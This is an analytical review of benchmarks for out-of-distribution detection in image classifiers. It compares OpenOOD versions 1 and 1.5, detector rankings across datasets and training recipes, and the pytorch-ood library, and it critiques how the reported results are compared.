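Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *No True State-of-the-Art?*, kept the training procedure fixed and varied the datasets. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested them on seven outlier sets. Excluding dataset pairs with overlapping classes left 16. They compared MSP, ODIN and a Mahalanobis detector that uses only the last feature layer, and chose all settings without using outlier data.

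The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs the first detector had the higher AUROC.

| Comparison | All training images | A tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN against MSP | 14 | 13 |
| Mahalanobis against MSP | 14 | 7 |
| Mahalanobis against ODIN | 12 | 3 |

The Mahalanobis detector did best with all the training images, but ODIN did best with a tenth of them. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the change to the covariance matrix, which takes many images to estimate. For a ResNet-34 with 512 features, the matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is only 5,000 images. They proposed a detector that averages the squared distances to stored images of each class, which requires no covariance matrix. With a tenth of the data, it beat the Mahalanobis detector on ten pairs but lost to ODIN on 13.

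Tuning on outliers did not produce a consistent ranking either. The tuned Mahalanobis detector beat the tuned ODIN on 11 pairs with all the data and on six pairs with a tenth of it.

Two artificial examples with points in a plane show why neither kind of score is always better. In the first, the outliers lie far from both the known points and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier grows more confident with distance from the boundary, so MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point gives 100%. In the second, the outliers lie close to both the boundary and a few stray training points, so MSP has an AUROC of 100% and the distance score has 32.5%.

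The paper's title overstates the result a little. If two detectors were equally good and the pairs were independent, a given detector would win at least 14 of the 16 pairs only about 0.2% of the time. The pairs aren't independent because they share three training sets, but MSP still looks like the weakest of the three detectors with full training data. Win counts also don't reflect the size of each lead.

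Tajwar and colleagues concluded that OOD detection is too broad a problem and that researchers should look for narrower settings in which one method consistently performs best. OpenOOD kept the broad problem but standardized how methods are tested on it.

### The first version

Yang and colleagues presented OpenOOD at NeurIPS in 2022 with nine benchmarks. One was MVTec AD, for anomaly detection, four split the classes of a single dataset as in open-set recognition, and four were OOD benchmarks with MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K as the known data. The code included 35 methods from all these fields.

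Yang and colleagues used one standard network for each in-distribution dataset, such as a ResNet-18 for CIFAR. For detectors with adjustable settings, they tried only the five most common values and chose the ones that worked best on validation images.

DRAEM and CutPaste, two defect detectors that ignore class labels, surprisingly outperformed the best post-hoc OOD detector, ViM, on the far outliers for CIFAR-100. Their AUROCs were 85.4% and 83.3%, compared with 82.4% for ViM. PatchCore was the best defect detector on MVTec AD but took more than 48 hours on each of the other benchmarks, so it has no results there.

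Some of the other results probably came from faults in the set-up. MCD, which trains on auxiliary outliers, had an AUROC of 25.7% on near outliers for CIFAR-10, far below chance. Yang and colleagues explain that such methods were not tuned for the auxiliary images they supplied. In the next version of OpenOOD, which used different auxiliary images, MCD reached 91.0%. In the earlier version, Yang and colleagues also ran every method only once because they lacked computing power.

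### Version 1.5 as a checklist

Version 1.5 came out in June 2023, and Zhang and colleagues published the journal article in October 2024. It has six benchmarks and supports 40 methods. The known data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 or ImageNet-1K, and the last two also have a full-spectrum version. Someone who wants to run a comparable test can follow its rules in this order:

1. Remove known classes and faulty files from the outlier sets. For CIFAR-10, OpenOOD deletes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images, and it doesn't use the badly shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files.
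2. Set aside some ID test images for validation. OpenOOD takes 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR images and 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet-1K images, and tests on the rest.
3. Set aside validation outliers from classes that do not occur among the test outliers.
4. Keep the classes of any auxiliary outliers out of the test as well, which version 1 failed to do.
5. Choose a detector's settings by its AUROC on the validation images.
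6. Use the same validation images to choose among saved versions of a network.
7. Give all methods the same network and training schedule unless a method requires its own. For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, this is a ResNet-18 trained for 100 epochs. For ImageNet-1K, it is usually a publicly available ResNet-50.
8. Train three times and report the mean and standard deviation. OpenOOD does this for every benchmark except ImageNet-1K.
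9. Report near and far outliers separately, along with the classification accuracy.

The repeated runs matter more for some methods than others. On far outliers for CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. OpenGAN, which trains a network to tell real features from generated ones, averages 54.6% with a standard deviation of 15.5 points, so a single run could have made it look worse than chance or fairly useful.

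The two versions of OpenOOD are not interchangeable. Version 1 counts ID images as positive and version 1.5 counts outliers as positive, so their FPR95 and AUPR values can't be compared. AUROC does not have this problem, but the outlier sets changed too. These are the near-OOD AUROCs:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, v1 | CIFAR-10, v1.5 | ImageNet-1K, v1 | ImageNet-1K, v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9% | 88.0% | 69.3% | 76.0% |
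| Nearest neighbour | 90.5% | 90.6% | 80.8% | 71.1% |
| ViM | 88.0% | 88.7% | 79.9% | 72.1% |
| ReAct | 87.6% | 87.1% | 79.3% | 77.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.5% | 84.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% |

On ImageNet-1K near-OOD data, the nearest-neighbour detector led MSP by 11.5 points in OpenOOD version 1 but trails it by 4.9 in version 1.5. The near-OOD sets included iNaturalist and OpenImage-O in version 1, but version 1.5 classifies those two as far-OOD and uses SSB-hard and NINCO as the near-OOD sets. A paper that cites "near-OOD results from OpenOOD" therefore needs to state the version.

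The near sets for CIFAR-10 hardly changed, and neither did most results. The exception is the Mahalanobis detector, which gained almost 18 points. That is more than seven times its standard deviation between training runs, so chance is an unlikely cause. Version 1.5 fixed some implementation errors. It also lists a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector separately, at 60.4%, so the two figures behind the gain may describe different detectors.

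### Rankings that reverse between benchmarks

When all detectors are evaluated under the same rules, differences in tuning and data splits can no longer explain why their rankings change from one dataset to another. Zhang and colleagues still found that no detector was best overall. The table gives the AUROC of several post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD version 1.5.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
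|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.64% | 92.96% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| GradNorm | 54.90% | 57.55% | 72.96% | 90.25% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80% | 92.20% | 76.99% | 86.38% |

On far outliers, ASH is more than 10 points ahead of MSP for ImageNet-1K but more than 12 points behind it for CIFAR-10. GradNorm beats MSP by 5 points on far outliers for ImageNet-1K but is close to chance on CIFAR-10.

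Nineteen post-hoc detectors have near-OOD results on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. The nearest-neighbour detector ranks first on CIFAR-10 but 15th on ImageNet-1K, while ASH ranks 16th on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet-1K. The rank correlation between the two datasets over all 19 detectors is only 0.28, so CIFAR-10 results are of little help in choosing a detector for an ImageNet-1K classifier.

ImageNet-200 is a much better guide to results on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues added it so that researchers with less computing power could run a large test. Its near-OOD results have a rank correlation of 0.83 with those for ImageNet-1K, even though the networks differ. But the order at the top changes, with ASH a point behind MSP on ImageNet-200's near-OOD sets.

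Relative Mahalanobis never leads in the table, but it beats MSP in every column. Someone who can't test several detectors might therefore prefer it to ASH, though it falls two points behind MSP on the far sets for ImageNet-200.

Detectors also differ in speed. Zhang and colleagues timed them on batches of 200 images with a ResNet-50 and found that MSP, the maximum logit and ReAct add almost no time to the classifier's own. They list ASH and the nearest-neighbour detector among those that can take orders of magnitude longer.

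### The effect of data augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training images, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours, to make them more varied. In version 1, PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, had the best near-OOD result for CIFAR-10, an AUROC of 93.1%. Yang and colleagues concluded that augmentation was the most effective type of method.

Version 1.5 tests six augmentations. Each is combined with MSP and ASH on both ImageNet benchmarks, and with ReAct on ImageNet-1K. The table shows how often an augmentation gave a higher AUROC than ordinary training.

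| Known data | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 16 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| ImageNet-200 | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Zhang and colleagues' general claim that augmentation helps is too broad. It holds for near outliers on ImageNet-1K, where all six augmentations also raised ASH's AUROC, but most of them made near-OOD detection worse on ImageNet-200. PixMix, for example, lowered MSP's AUROC there from 83.3% to 82.2%.

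AugMix is the only augmentation that helped every time. Its largest gain was four points, with ASH on near outliers for ImageNet-1K.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images lead a classifier to rely more on features related to the class and less on accidental ones, such as fine patterns in the pixels. Their StyleAugment results don't fit this explanation well. StyleAugment repaints images in other styles so that the classifier must rely on shape rather than texture, but it lowered MSP's near-OOD AUROC on both ImageNet benchmarks. It also lowered accuracy, which may explain part of the loss.

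### Dependence on the training recipe

On ImageNet-1K, all the post-hoc results in the rankings table come from one ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe, though many public networks now use newer ones. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) used OpenOOD's code to test 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet-1K in different ways. They used the near- and far-OOD sets from OpenOOD version 1.5 and added MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the artificial images from NINCO.

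They then split the variation in AUROC by cause. The type of outlier accounted for 34% of it. The combination of network and detector accounted for 21%, far more than either the network or the detector alone. When they left out the near outliers, on which all detectors perform poorly, the combination's share rose to 33%.

ASH, ReAct, SCALE and several others performed best or nearly best on the network with the original training. Krumpl and colleagues infer that these detectors have become specialized for it. Recipes such as MixUp and CutMix, which combine two training images into one, change the pattern of activations, so ReAct's cap on activations may no longer separate outliers from ID images.

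SCALE still had the best average rank over the 56 networks, 5.2 out of 21, so a specialized detector can be a good choice on average. The Gram detector came second, at 6.5, and its rank varied less. Its high placement is puzzling because Gram is one of the weakest detectors in version 1.5, with AUROCs of 61.7% and 79.7% on the near and far sets for ImageNet-1K. Gram may perform better on the added digits and artificial images, or the two papers may have used different implementations or settings.

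Krumpl and colleagues also question whether more accurate classifiers detect outliers better, as the strong correlations Vaze and colleagues found across architectures had suggested. Among networks with accuracies up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the original recipe, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. Above that level it was −0.08, which is so close to zero that accuracy is almost no help in predicting AUROC in that range, though they describe the overall pattern as a rise followed by a fall. The rise may partly reflect how the networks were trained, since many of those below 76.2% had trained on images altered to fool them.

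A single AUROC also doesn't show how a detector scores images the classifier mislabels. Krumpl and colleagues compared outliers with ID images that the network labelled correctly and, separately, with those it labelled wrongly. MSP's AUROC was 90.7% against the correctly labelled images and 67.7% against the wrongly labelled ones, while Gram's was 89.7% against both. On these figures, a user who wants only new classes flagged would prefer Gram, and one who wants wrong labels flagged would prefer MSP.

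Krumpl and colleagues consider the leading methods on established benchmarks generally reliable for networks trained with the original recipe. For networks trained differently, they recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics, or a separate test on the specific network. They also want benchmarks to include many differently trained networks. This is practical for post-hoc detectors because many trained networks are already public, but much less so for methods that retrain the classifier.

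#### Predicting which detector will suit a network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to choose detectors using only properties of the network. They measured how tightly the training features of each class cluster and how well the class means line up with the weights of the last layer. A simple model uses eight such measurements to predict which of 22 detection scores will do well. They fitted it on VGG-13 networks and tested it on ResNet-18 networks, without using any outliers to choose detectors for the new networks.

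The model selects about eight scores per network. The next table shows the gap in AUGRC, an error-based metric in which lower is better, between the best score on each list and the best of all 22. CTM, which compares an image's features with the class means, was the best single choice for all networks.

| Choice | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always CTM | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random list of the same length | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
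| Predicted list | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted list cuts the shortfall by 36% to 65% compared with random lists. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier emphasize the 55% to 80% reduction compared with CTM, but that comparison is less fair because a list of eight has eight chances to include a good score, and even a random list beats CTM. A user would still have to pick one score from the list. On 47 ImageNet networks, the predicted lists were no better than random ones, so the method does not yet replace testing.

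### A leaderboard with public test images

OpenOOD's online leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, opened in June 2023 and covers more than 35 methods and their combinations. Researchers can test a network with a few lines of code and submit the result. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that OpenOOD's published comparisons predate detectors such as NNGuide, fDBD and CTM, so the best method in those tables may no longer be the best available. However, Krumpl and colleagues used OpenOOD's code in 2026 to test NNGuide and fDBD.

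All of OpenOOD's test images are public and researchers run the evaluation themselves, whereas MVTec AD 2 keeps some of its labels on a server. OpenOOD's validation rules prevent the automatic search from tuning on test outliers, but researchers can still choose which designs to pursue and publish after seeing results on the same few outlier sets. Testing on new outliers that nobody used during development would show how much of the progress since 2023 is specific to those sets.

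A 2023 framework by Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv tailors the outlier set to each detector. It sorts ImageNet-21K images into difficulty levels by the score the detector gives them, then reports an AUROC for each level. Zhang and colleagues object that this takes too much computation and that comparisons are ambiguous because every detector is tested on different outliers. Both objections are reasonable for a leaderboard, but the sorted images could still show someone who has already chosen a detector which outliers it misses.

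### Medical images and other domains

OpenOOD's known classes are everyday objects and animals, while most applications have narrower classes. Zhang and colleagues tried the OpenOOD code on a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face. The outliers were textures and scenes, which contain no faces.

| Outliers | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 58.4% | 59.6% | 45.3% |
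| Places | 39.7% | 41.5% | 63.7% |

At least one score did clearly better than chance on each set, which they take as strong evidence that the framework applies to other tasks. But no single score did so on both sets, and a user wouldn't know which to choose without seeing the outliers. The experiment shows that the code runs on a new task, but it doesn't show that the detectors work there.

Medical images have their own benchmark, Gutbrod and colleagues' *OpenMIBOOD*. According to Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, feature-based scores lead there, whereas ASH and ReAct lead the post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50. SCALE, which had the best average rank across Krumpl and colleagues' 56 networks, did worse than chance on near outliers in OpenMIBOOD's surgical videos. A hospital that chose its detector from an ImageNet ranking could therefore get one that tends to rate unfamiliar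 images as more normal than familiar ones.

The standard benchmarks are less useful for ecology than their datasets suggest. OpenOOD uses iNaturalist's plant photographs only as far outliers for ImageNet classifiers. A botanist needs to know whether a plant classifier can detect species outside its training classes, which is a near-OOD problem where the known classes are plant species rather than ImageNet categories. The bird portion of the Semantic Shift Benchmark by Vaze and colleagues tests a similar problem.

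### pytorch-ood

The Python library pytorch-ood is an alternative to OpenOOD. Kirchheim, Langer and Ortmeier (2026) describe it in *pytorch-ood*, which the Journal of Open Source Software published in October 2026 after three people publicly reviewed it. An earlier paper on the library appeared in 2022.

Zhang and colleagues compared OpenOOD with pytorch-ood in May 2023, when pytorch-ood had 19 methods, and made three criticisms of pytorch-ood's evaluation. The evaluation still included the badly shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files. It also used ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because they fooled MSP on a ResNet-50, which puts MSP at a disadvantage when it is tested on that network. It treated drawings and corrupted photographs of known classes as outliers.

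The first two are faults in a benchmark, although a library may reasonably keep old datasets so that people can reproduce old results. Whether the third is a fault depends on what the detector is for. Anyone comparing pytorch-ood results with OpenOOD's should use the same outlier sets and either count shifted images of known classes as ID or leave them out.
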